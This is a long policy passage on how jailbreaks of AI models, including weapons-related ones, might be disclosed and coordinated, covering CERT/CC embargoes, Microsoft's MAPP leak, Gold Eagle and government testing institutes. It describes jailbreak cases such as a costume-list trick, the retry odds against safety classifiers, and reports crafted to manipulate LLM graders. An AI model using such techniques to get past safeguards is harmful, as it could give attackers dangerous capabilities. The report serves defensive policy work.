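A software flaw is best patched before its embargo ends, but when CERT/CC publishes an unpatched one, the result is still tolerable because the people who run the software can switch it off, disconnect it from the internet or watch for attacks. A library that uses Marlow can stop using it too, but that would not prevent an attacker from opening his own account and asking about nerve gas. Publishing the details of an unfixed weapons jailbreak would therefore mainly help attackers.

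Companies take CERT/CC's 45-day deadline seriously because they know it will publish. The deadline is a weaker threat when the flaw is a working biological jailbreak, because companies know that no responsible coordinator would publish one. The coordinator could instead threaten to announce that a named company had left a severe jailbreak unfixed for 45 days. This would be very informative to the company's customers and regulators without revealing much to attackers.

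An embargo for jailbreaks could therefore end in stages. After 45 days, the coordinator would disclose that the jailbreak exists, how severe it is, which companies it affects and what each has done. It would describe the class of technique only after retesting the jailbreak on every company's current model and finding that it hardly ever worked. The exact prompt might stay confidential indefinitely, because developers can reuse it in tests and few other people need it.

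Somebody would have to define "hardly ever". If a classifier blocked 99% of attempts, slightly below the rate Anthropic reports for the Fable 5 technique, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 independent attempts. A company can make this harder by suspending accounts that keep triggering the classifier, so the coordinator should test how the whole service responds to repeated attempts, as well as how often a single prompt gets through.

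Models that anyone can download are a harder case. The developer can improve the next version but cannot add safeguards to copies people already have, so the jailbreak will keep working on them. Since waiting for a fix won't help, the coordinator might do better to keep the prompt secret, skip the usual timetable, and promptly tell governments that anyone who works out how to reach the capability can use it.

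### Does a public number help attackers?

The record attached to a CVE number, unlike the number itself, can reveal a flaw to attackers as well as defenders, because it names the product and describes the problem. Publishing the record is usually still worthwhile for software, since thousands of organisations need to check whether they run the faulty version. Far fewer people need a description of a flaw in a hosted AI model, because its single operator can fix it for everybody.

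A number identifying a jailbreak is useful even without a description. It would let a company say which jailbreaks it had fixed without revealing how they worked, and help a coordinator recognise duplicates. CERT/CC often assigns numbers before it publishes, so a jailbreak could have one throughout its embargo.

CVE numbers would need some adjustment to track jailbreaks. The file-name flaw received four CVE numbers because it affected four separately maintained products, but a transferable jailbreak is more naturally recorded as one technique with a list of vulnerable models. It is also hard to say when a reworded jailbreak becomes a new one. CERT/CC's own tracking numbers, which it used for the jailbreaks in 2025, may be a better starting point because they can cover a general weakness across many companies.

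### Who checks a chemical recipe?

CERT/CC's analysts can test whether a program overwrites a protected file, but judging whether a chatbot's instructions would produce a nerve agent takes a chemist, preferably one with access to classified government knowledge. The clearinghouse would therefore need the outside specialists whom Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

The analysts and the specialists don't need to see the same material. An analyst could confirm that the jailbreak works and pass only the answer to the chemist, who would grade it without seeing the prompt. Neither could then leak both the method and a confirmed result. The separation would be incomplete, because an analyst who runs the jailbreak also sees the answer, but it would limit how many people have both the prompt and the answer.

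The chemist's verdict is itself hazardous because it could tell someone who wants to make a weapon which of a chatbot's recipes would work. Someone with ten recipes could submit them all to a clearinghouse and learn that the seventh was correct, which is expert help the model could not give him. This is the best argument for checking the identities of people who submit weapons jailbreaks, and for telling them only that a report has qualified. CERT/CC can accept pseudonyms because a finder who demonstrates a software flaw already knows that it works.

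FLARE-AI has no special route for weapons information. Its opening questions single out only child sexual abuse material, where possessing the evidence can itself be a crime. Child-safety groups that advised on the design suggested sending the evidence in those cases straight to a specialist authority and a cleaned-up report to FLARE-AI. The same split would suit chemical and biological findings, since CERT/CC forwards the contents of reports to companies and its form was built for ordinary software flaws.

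### Reports written by AI

Any coordinator would also have to cope with the number of reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites security engineer Jerry Gamblin, who counted 18,247 new CVE records by mid-April, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025. He forecast 70,135 for the whole year, compared with 48,171 in 2025. His forecast implies a faster rate later in the year, because the 174 a day he measured would add up to only about 63,500.

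Raw reports are growing faster than checked flaws, judging by a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July. Some participants said they were getting ten times as many reports as before, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Several said that AI-written reports now look professional even when they are wrong, so staff can no longer dismiss the bad ones at a glance. Backlogs and burnout were common complaints. The organisers treated their poll as a trial run, and people with a backlog may have been more likely to attend, so the forum is better evidence of what the problem looks like than of how widespread it is.

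Gamblin argued at the forum that talk of an apocalypse was misplaced, because a longer catalogue mostly means that people are documenting more flaws, and only a small fraction of them need urgent action. This is less reassuring for a coordinator than for someone who reads the catalogue, because the coordinator has to examine each report to find out whether it is urgent.

Fixing flaws is slower still. Risky Bulletin reports that six weeks after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the company and its partners had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. They had confirmed more than 1,500 serious ones, of which almost 100 had patches. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* that CISA stopped publishing its weekly vulnerability lists in September to concentrate on helping companies decide what to fix first. Gold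 Eagle, the new federal clearinghouse, also has the job of removing duplicates.

FLARE-AI could make this worse. A worthless report that one person submits in a few minutes would take up ten hours if it went to ten organisations and each spent an hour on it. The security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted expected a flood of jailbreak reports that differed only slightly in wording, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning.

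Jailbreaks are easier to check than software flaws in one respect, because a machine can try them. The clearinghouse could run each submitted prompt a hundred times in a secure system, grade the answers automatically, and send a chemist only those that seemed to work. But it would have to be careful about using a language model as the grader. Erick Galinkin of Nvidia warned the forum that AI systems for sorting reports can fail without any clear sign and that people can manipulate them. Jailbreak reports are especially risky to give such a system because they contain text designed to make language models misbehave.

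### Dependence on one funder

The CVE catalogue nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE, a non-profit, runs it under contract to CISA, its sole sponsor, and CISA extended the contract only at the last minute. *Policy Pulse* reports that the extension was for 11 months, so the same problem could have returned in March 2026, but it did not. CSO, a security magazine, reports that the CVE board was told in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March", and CISA now describes the programme as fully funded.

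Lindsey Cerkovnik, a CISA official, said in April 2026 that funding had "never been an issue". The last-minute extension makes this hard to believe, and a government shutdown was complicating CISA's spending when she said it. Security teams around the world rely on these numbers, yet one agency's contract decision could have interrupted the supply of new ones.

CERT/CC has a similar weakness. The Defense Department funded it in 2000, and CISA sponsors its vulnerability notes today. When CISA moved its cases to VINCE-NT, CERT/CC kept its old platform but was no longer the route to the government's main cyber-defence agency. CISA may have had good reasons, such as closer links with its internal tools, but the move shows how much a single sponsor can change a coordinator's work.

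A clearinghouse funded by AI companies would have a conflict of interest, because it would be grading its funders' products. CISA argues that private bodies should not control the CVE programme because they put shareholder value ahead of national security. That argument serves CISA's own interests, but it has some force here too. Government money is not neutral either, since the government was a party to the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026. Several funders with multi-year commitments that expire at different times would be safer than a single funder.

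A clearinghouse would also need a plan for its files in case it ran out of money. If the CVE contract had lapsed, people could still have read copies of the existing records, which were already public. But an unfunded clearinghouse could leave unfixed jailbreaks, and perhaps correct instructions for making weapons, on servers with no staff to guard them.

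## The suspected leak from Microsoft's early-warning programme for security firms

A clearinghouse that warns many organisations has to trust every one of them to keep the warning secret. Microsoft has faced this problem since 2008 with the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives about 100 security firms details of flaws in Microsoft's software before it releases the patches. In July 2025 attackers began using one of those flaws the day before the patch came out, and Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details.

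### Why security firms hear first

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. An attacker can compare the patched program with the old one to find the flaw, then attack customers who have not yet installed the patch. When it launched MAPP, Microsoft (2008) said that attack code sometimes appeared within hours of a release. MAPP members use their head start to write rules that let antivirus programs and similar products recognise and block such attacks, so a hospital that takes a week to install the patch has some protection in the meantime.

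According to Microsoft's current rules, members receive technical details and occasionally "proof-of-concept" code, a working demonstration of the attack. Such code is as sensitive as the exact prompt in a warning about a jailbreak. Members sign a confidentiality agreement, may not sell attack tools, and must build their own protections. Thirty days after each Patch Tuesday, they report which flaws they have protected customers against. These reports help Microsoft spot members who do nothing with the information, but not those who use it properly and also pass it on.

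Under an earlier version of the rules, Microsoft notified new members 24 hours before the patch and more experienced members five days before. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reports that a small group of vetted firms could be notified up to two weeks before.

### The SharePoint attacks

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, and the flaws affected only customers who ran it on their own servers. Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025) gives the dates of the notices to members. The dates come from Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the hacking contest where a Vietnamese researcher first demonstrated the attack.

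| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrates the attack in Berlin and wins $100,000 |
| 24 June | First notice to MAPP members, 14 days before the patch |
| 3 July | Second notice, five days before the patch |
| 7 July | Third notice, one day before the patch, and the first attempted attacks |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch that turns out to be incomplete |
| 17 July | Mass attacks begin |
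| 20 July | Microsoft issues an emergency update |

The gaps of 14 days, five days and one day match the programme's tiers, so the three notices probably went to different groups of members. If so, most members learned of the flaws only on the day the attacks began, and the few told earlier had far more time to leak them.

Eye Security's *SharePoint Attacks* (2025) describes a scan of over 27,000 servers between 18 and 23 July, which found 396 compromised systems at 145 organisations in 41 countries. The true total is probably higher, since infections were still rising during the scan. Press reports often say that more than 400 organisations were affected, but that figure is a count of servers. ProPublica reports that the attackers reached the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, although the Energy Department said the agency was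 "minimally impacted".

### Did a member leak the flaws?

Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) says that attackers were trying to use the flaws as early as 7 July. It names two Chinese state groups and a third group that it believes, with moderate confidence, is based in China. Beijing denies involvement. At least some members had the details by then, but nobody has publicly shown that any member passed them on.

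Childs thinks the "likeliest scenario" is that someone in the programme used the information to write the attack. Experts told The Wire China that it was unusual for several groups to start attacking at once. The timing also supports him, but less strongly than it seems to. About seven and a half weeks passed between the contest and the patch, and the first notice went out two weeks before the patch. Attackers who worked out the flaws independently and struck on a random day in that period would have had about a one in four chance of striking after the first notice.

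Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* also quotes Childs's argument to The Register that the attackers had an exploit that got past a patch released the next day. This would be striking if the 7 July exploit could get past the patch. However, Microsoft links the 7 July attempts to the two original flaws, and anyone who attacked after the patch's release on 8 July could have studied it and looked for a way round it.

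The details could also have come from somewhere else. The Zero Day Initiative, the researcher and Microsoft's own engineers presumably had them from May. ProPublica found that a team in China had maintained SharePoint for years, though it is unclear whether anyone on that team had a role in the attacks. There may also have been no leak, and the attackers may have worked out the details themselves after the contest drew public attention to SharePoint. Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable noted that one researcher had used Google's Gemini to help reproduce the attack, and said the attackers might have done something similar.

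Even if a member leaked the flaws, the leak may not explain most of the damage. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) dates the first mass wave to 17 July, days after someone demonstrated the exploit on X. Attackers who joined then did not need a source inside the programme.

Microsoft does not appear to have announced the result of its investigation into the suspected leak. In August 2025, Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reported that the company would not disclose the investigation's status. The restrictions Microsoft then placed on Chinese members do not confirm that Beijing passes the programme's information to hackers, since a company that merely suspected a leak would have good reason to impose them too. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) disagrees,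 arguing that the restrictions appear to confirm it.

The programme has had one confirmed breach. Wee's *MAPP update taking action to decrease risk of information disclosure* announced that Microsoft had expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, in 2012 for breaking its confidentiality agreement. Microsoft also suspected a leak in 2021, when attackers broke into Exchange, its email server software. According to Gizmodo Australia, some of the programme's 80 members had received demonstration code for the Exchange flaws. Help Net Security's *As attacks on Exchange servers escalate, Microsoft investigates potential PoC exploit leak* reports that some of the attackers' tools resembled that code. The resemblance is better evidence of a leak than timing, but Microsoft never publicly confirmed one in that case either.

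### When the law requires a member to tell

A Chinese firm in the programme may be legally required to report a flaw that it has promised Microsoft to keep secret. According to The Wire China, rules that China issued in 2021 require companies to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security firm SentinelOne, found that the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, can see whatever companies report. A contract with Microsoft is unlikely to exempt a Chinese firm from these rules.

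A firm could argue that it did not "discover" a flaw that Microsoft described to it, but few firms would want to argue this with their own government. Some also have an incentive to report flaws. The Wire China counted at least 19 Chinese members, 12 of which were official supporters of a flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security. Ten of those 12 had a status that requires at least 20 submissions a year, including three critical flaws. Members could easily use Microsoft's notices to meet that quota, though nobody has shown that any did.

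Whether the 48-hour limit creates a conflict depends on how early a firm hears of a flaw. A firm that hears 24 hours before the patch can wait until the flaw is public and still report on time, but one that hears five days ahead has to break either its promise or, if the rules apply, the law.

The same conflict could arise if a clearinghouse sent a jailbreak to DeepSeek, as CERT/CC did in 2025, although it is unclear whether the Chinese rules cover jailbreaks. Other governments could pass similar laws. An intermediary should therefore ask every applicant what it might have to hand over, and to whom, before sending it anything.

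### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft now asks applicants this question. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Microsoft limited access for members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. These members would no longer get demonstration code. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code* (2025), they would get "a more general written description" at the same time as the patch. The current rules let them have general information six hours before the patch.

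| Tier | When members hear | Open to firms that must report flaws? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Six hours before the patch | Yes, without demonstration code |
| Entry+ | 24 hours before | No |
| Advance Notification Service | Five days before | No |
| Validate | Timing not published; by invitation only | No |

This is a sensible rule because Microsoft can apply it without proving who leaked. It also removes the legal conflict, since a firm can keep a secret for six hours and then report well within the 48-hour limit. But the rule doesn't prevent leaks by a dishonest employee at a member firm in another country, or by a hacker who has broken into that firm's network.

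It also disadvantages people who have done nothing wrong. Microsoft still lists Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Baidu as members, and their customers may now get protection later than other people. FDD wants American companies to exclude Chinese firms from such programmes altogether, which would leave those customers even worse off. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that having Chinese members is still useful because it gives the United States more insight into what China can do.

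### How the risk grows with membership

If each of *n* members independently has a probability *p* of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula applies to an attacker who keeps retrying a jailbreak.

If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 10 members and 63% with 100. To keep it below 5% with 100 members, each could leak only about once in 2,000 years on average.

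MAPP's history suggests that each member has less than a 1% chance of leaking in a given year. If the programme averaged 80 members over its first 17 years, it had about 1,360 member-years. It had one leak in that time, or three if the suspected leaks of 2021 and 2025 were both real. That puts *p* between 0.07% and 0.22%, and the yearly chance that at least one of 100 members leaks between 7% and 20%. These rough figures are probably too low, because a careful spy would leave no sign of a leak.

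The assumption that members leak independently is clearly wrong for MAPP. Several members answer to the same government, which could demand information from all of them at once. With *p* at 1%, 19 independent firms would have a 17% chance of at least one leak in a year. If one government's decision determined whether all 19 leaked, the chance would be only 1%, but a leak would give that government 19 sources. Hackers could likewise break into several members through a product they all use.

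Members also differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose 99 members each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one has a 50% chance. The chance of at least one leak is about 55%. Removing the risky member cuts it to 9%, while removing 90 of the others cuts it only to 50%. Careful vetting can therefore reduce the risk more than shrinking the membership, if the intermediary can identify the risky member.

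### Fewer recipients, less detail and later notice

An intermediary for jailbreaks could have far fewer recipients than MAPP. Microsoft needs to warn many security firms because its customers run the software themselves and are slow to patch it, but a hosted AI model has a single operator. If each of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum had a 1% chance of leaking in a year, sending a jailbreak only to them would carry about a 6% chance of a leak.

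A MAPP notice needs to stay secret for at most two weeks, but instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous indefinitely. Ten recipients who each keep such an output for ten years carry the same 63% risk of a leak as 100 recipients who keep it for one year. Recipients should therefore delete dangerous outputs as soon as they have finished with them.

Giving members less detail makes a leak less useful to attackers, but it also makes members' work harder, because they use demonstration code to test their protections. AI is also reducing the benefit of withholding the code. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* (2026) says that an attacker can now turn a flaw into a working exploit within hours, so even a written description six hours ahead could be enough for a skilled attacker.

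Giving members later notice has a similar drawback. If they heard only when the patch came out, nobody could leak a flaw early through the programme, but defenders and attackers would start work at the same moment, as they did before 2008. Microsoft says that 38% of critical flaws from Patch Tuesday remain unpatched for more than five days, which leaves many customers relying on their security firm's protections. In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), Microsoft also expects its monthly releases to keep growing as AI finds more flaws, so a single leak could expose more of them and be more valuable to a thief.

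### Marked copies

An intermediary can also give each recipient a slightly different copy of a warning, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the leaker. For example, the Marlow prompt could use "costumes" or "outfits", and "last scene" or "final scene". Seven such choices give 128 (2⁷) versions, enough for every member of MAPP. The intermediary would have to test that every version still worked.

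These marks have weaknesses. Two recipients who compare their copies can see where they differ, and anyone can have a language model reword the text. An attacker who writes his own code from a warning about a software flaw may reproduce none of the marks. Marks also help only after a leak, though members who know about them may be more careful.

A mark is harder to remove when it is part of the shared information itself. An intermediary with several jailbreaks for the same weakness could give each recipient a different one to test, and see which turned up in an attack. Staggered notices can work similarly. If the SharePoint attacks had begun on 1 July, suspicion within the programme would have fallen on the few firms that received the first notice. But the attacks began on 7 July, when all three notices had gone out or were about to.

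Microsoft says it takes "both known and confidential" steps to prevent misuse, which may include marking copies. Secrecy makes sense because a leaker who knew what to look for could remove the marks. But it also means other members cannot tell whether Microsoft failed to find a leaker in 2025 or found one and said nothing.

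## Gold Eagle and government testing institutes as holders of dangerous findings

Unlike Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum, a government can show a suspected nerve-agent recipe to a chemist with a security clearance. It also doesn't sell a chatbot. In July 2026 the US government opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. American and British government institutes were already testing leading companies' models before release. Neither Gold Eagle nor the institutes have a published procedure for warning one AI company about a jailbreak found at another.

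### What the June 2026 order covers

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse on 2 June 2026, ten days before his administration restricted Fable 5. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House, as well as CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could choose whether to take part.

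The order requires the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for "software vulnerabilities" so that organisations do not duplicate each other's scans of the same code. The clearinghouse must also find and confirm flaws itself, help decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

The order does not mention jailbreaks. A bug in the website that runs a chatbot would qualify as a software vulnerability, but the costume-list trick that gets Marlow to spoil endings probably would not. Officials could interpret the term broadly enough to include jailbreaks, and CERT/CC accepted two in 2025 without a special mandate. But at Gold Eagle's launch, the White House (2026) described it only as a way to secure software and networks.

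Section 3 of the order does concern AI models, but it doesn't fill this gap. It sets up classified tests of how good models are at hacking, not of how easily someone can get past their safeguards. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and their developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.

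### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), 12 days after the order's deadline. The Treasury manages it, with help from CISA and the Pentagon. Companies, infrastructure operators and open-source projects submit reports. Officials also planned to use closed models such as Mythos to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

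Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, helped build the intake system. In August, CISA and the Treasury released a tool for the first round of sorting. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) explains that the tool takes in reports, helps confirm them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, CERT/CC's website. Engineers from industry and government then work out which flaws to fix first, according to a senior official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

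Suppose AI tools at three banks find the same flaw in an open-source program in the same week. Without a clearinghouse, the volunteer who maintains the program gets three differently worded reports and has to work out that they describe the same bug. If Gold Eagle works well, she gets a single confirmed report, and other organisations that use the program hear when a patch is ready.

The government has published little about how the tool recognises duplicates or ranks flaws. An editor at the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, only that automation and AI would "analyze and prioritize" reports before they reached CERT/CC. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Gunter Ollmann, the technology chief of the security firm Cobalt, wants to know how the models rate severity and who is taking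 part. His request is reasonable, because a maintainer who can't see why a flaw in her software ranked low can't tell whether the model assessed it incorrectly.

Gold Eagle cannot make anyone report a flaw, write a patch or install one. CISA can order civilian federal agencies, but not private companies, to install patches. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Muncaster that even agencies are missing mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws in CISA's catalogue, which lists more than 1,600 that attackers are known to have used.

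Companies also have to keep using their other reporting channels. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes CISA's advice to continue using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure". It adds that a company under attack should report the incident separately.

### Doubts about Gold Eagle, and its state in late 2026

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive found experts sceptical about most of Gold Eagle's functions. Katie Moussouris thought checking reports, merging duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well". But she doubted the government could coordinate scanning, because researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they liked. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, said confirming flaws had become less of a problem, since organisations had got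 better at telling real ones from AI-generated nonsense.

The experts were most positive about sharing information on patches. The government knows which systems foreign spies and criminals are targeting, so it can tell a small water company which of a hundred patches to install immediately. Smaller operators would benefit most because they can't afford to find this out themselves.

Staffing is a more serious problem. Moussouris said that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait weeks or months. Krell objected that finding flaws faster does not create "the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" needed to fix them. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, saw no need for Gold Eagle. He said the private sector was already doing a great job and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. Corridor sells AI coding security,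 and Lorenc's firm has launched its own coordination project, so neither Stamos nor Lorenc is a neutral judge of a government alternative. Moussouris's point about analysts is harder to dismiss because it applies to any clearinghouse that relies on CERT/CC.

CISA has continued to weaken. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. In May an industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). In October DiMolfetta reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was leaving (*CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, 2026).

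That month Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in it. Four weeks later, Geller (2026) found in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency was still missing from public discussion of the group. So an AI company with a serious finding could plausibly contact the Treasury, the new task force, CISA or the NSA.

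CISA has moved its casework to VINCE-NT, although its August tool opened cases in the older VINCE. The notice about the move on CERT/CC's reporting form does not mention Gold Eagle, so finders cannot learn from it where they should now report AI-discovered flaws.

The White House's July announcement gave no figures for the reports Gold Eagle had received or the flaws it had helped to fix. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline early, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". One useful measure would be the time from a report's arrival to a patch, compared with the time for similar flaws that never went through Gold Eagle.

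### What the testing institutes know, and whom they tell

The second government route is through two institutes that test AI models, the AI Security Institute in the UK's technology department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. Because each tests models from several companies, they are among the few bodies that can discover that one jailbreak works on all of those models. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the British institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

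The institutes tell the developer a great deal. CAISI, under its earlier name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In return, it planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

OpenAI described the results of one such collaboration in September 2025. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute had sent more than a dozen reports about OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had let the testers see things that ordinary users cannot, such as the reasoning of its safety monitors. This access made the testing more effective, but it also means an institute's reports can contain trade secrets.

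It is much less clear what the institutes tell other developers. The announcement of the 2024 agreements covered feedback to the company under test but not to its competitors. The British institute has left open how to handle attacks that transfer between models. The institutes may already warn several companies privately, but a finder has no published rule to rely on.

They could do this without revealing anyone's secrets. If a tester at an institute discovered the costume-list trick on Marlow, she could try it on Quill and Dewey and tell each maker only about its own model. Quill's maker would get the prompt and a success rate without learning that Marlow had failed first. This is harder when a company supplies the jailbreak, because a confidentiality agreement may cover the prompt. Future testing agreements should therefore allow an institute to use any jailbreak it receives to test other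 companies' models.

Published results usually don't name the models. In May 2024 the British institute identified five models only by colours. In December 2025 it reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two unnamed models released six months apart. This shows that safeguards can improve quickly, but without names it doesn't help a hospital choose between two models.

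CAISI has been more willing to name Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. An innocent explanation is that CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation to test its models, which anyone can download. Even so, a Chinese developer might hesitate to send its findings to a tester in the US Commerce Department.

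An institute also has to decide what to do with its own attack techniques. In February 2026 the British institute's researchers published a new method of finding jailbreaks, which CNAS says made jailbreaks easier to discover. Publication lets every developer test its defences, including those with no agreement with the institute. It also creates an idea hazard, because attackers learn of the method. The people who invented the method decided to accept that risk, and it would have been better for someone without a stake in the paper to decide.

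### CNAS's standing process and the delayed AI-ISAC

CNAS wants the US government to set up a permanent process for handling jailbreaks, run jointly by CAISI and the NSA. The two agencies would meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. When they received a new jailbreak, they would reproduce it, try variations, test it on models from across the industry, and grade its severity. They would then share the information within the government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limited the risk. Finally, they would choose a response proportionate to the grade.

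The CNAS proposal mentions sharing within the government and testing across the industry, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to notify the other developers whose models fail. Those developers are the people most able to fix the problem. If Marlow's maker reported the costume-list trick, officials might learn that Quill and Dewey had the same flaw before their makers did. It would be easy to add a rule that every affected developer be told as soon as the agencies confirm the result.

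The power to authorise disclosure also needs limits. The government can decide what its own employees publish, but it has less control over a private researcher who found a jailbreak without its help, because American courts rarely let officials stop someone from publishing. CNAS doesn't say what would happen if she refused to wait. In practice the agencies would have to persuade her, which would be easier if they gave her a date when she could publish.

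An older plan, for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), has made less visible progress. The US AI Action Plan called for the center in July 2025, with the Department of Homeland Security leading it. Many industries already have such centres, in which members exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The new one would share intelligence about AI security threats to critical infrastructure. In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA said it was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

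Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the White House's announcement of Gold Eagle mentions the AI-ISAC. Gold Eagle and the AI-ISAC would overlap, but Gold Eagle handles individual software flaws, whereas the AI-ISAC could warn a water company that criminals were using a jailbroken model to attack companies like it. Most of the AI-ISAC's members would need only that warning, not a copy of the jailbreak.

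### What a government can add

The best reason to involve a government is that it already holds secrets relevant to the most dangerous findings. A private chemist can often judge whether instructions look plausible, but government weapons laboratories know which designs have worked. Anthropic's nuclear classifier depended on this kind of knowledge. Without it, an intermediary might waste weeks on harmless instructions that don't work or, worse, overlook a recipe that does.

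Another advantage of a government agency is that a legislature could give it the power to demand an answer from an AI company within a week. When xAI sent an automated reply to a report about chemical weapons, the finder could do little more than wait or publish. Gold Eagle has no such power, and Executive Order 14409 expressly avoids creating a mandatory licensing system for AI models, so this is more an argument for a future law than for anything that exists now.

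A government also has no model of its own competing with Claude or ChatGPT, which should make its grades more credible than those of the Frontier Model Forum's members. But it is a large customer of AI companies and can have strong views about a particular supplier, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

### When an agency would rather keep the flaw

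Some of the agencies that protect computers also break into them, and a software flaw that nobody else knows about helps them do so until it is fixed. The US government decides what to do with such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current public rules date from 2017. A board with members from about ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Commerce Department, weighs the benefits of telling the software's maker against those of keeping the flaw secret for intelligence, police or military use. The NSA provides the board's secretariat.

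The risk of keeping a software flaw secret became clear in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack code for a Windows flaw that the NSA had used for years. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. The WannaCry attack then used the flaw to disrupt hospitals and businesses around the world.

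The public knows little about how often the board decides to keep a flaw secret. According to a report made public in 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had originally decided to keep secret. The report did not include how many flaws the government was still keeping secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it disclosed.

Executive Order 14409 does not say whether flaws that companies send to Gold Eagle can go through this process, although the NSA helps to shape the clearinghouse. A company that reports a flaw still knows about it and can fix it or publish, so the NSA would gain at most some extra time. But a small delay might be all it needs, and the suspicion alone could discourage people from reporting. The government could address much of this problem by promising in writing to use submissions only for defence.

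The conflict is different for jailbreaks. The NSA has little need to jailbreak an American model if its developer will supply a version with fewer restrictions. It would have far more use for a jailbreak of a model that a foreign government relies on, particularly if the jailbreak exposed confidential data. An agency that received a jailbreak that works on both OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models might therefore want to warn only OpenAI, leaving DeepSeek's users exposed.

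The NSA's role in model testing raises a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that, under the order, the NSA helps set the threshold for advanced cyber capability and makes the final decision on which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as the Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres do not depend on AI developers for funding, and they already have secure facilities and staff with relevant experience. But they depend on the government, so they would be better at catching honest mistakes than at resisting government pressure.

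### Politics, public records and foreign companies

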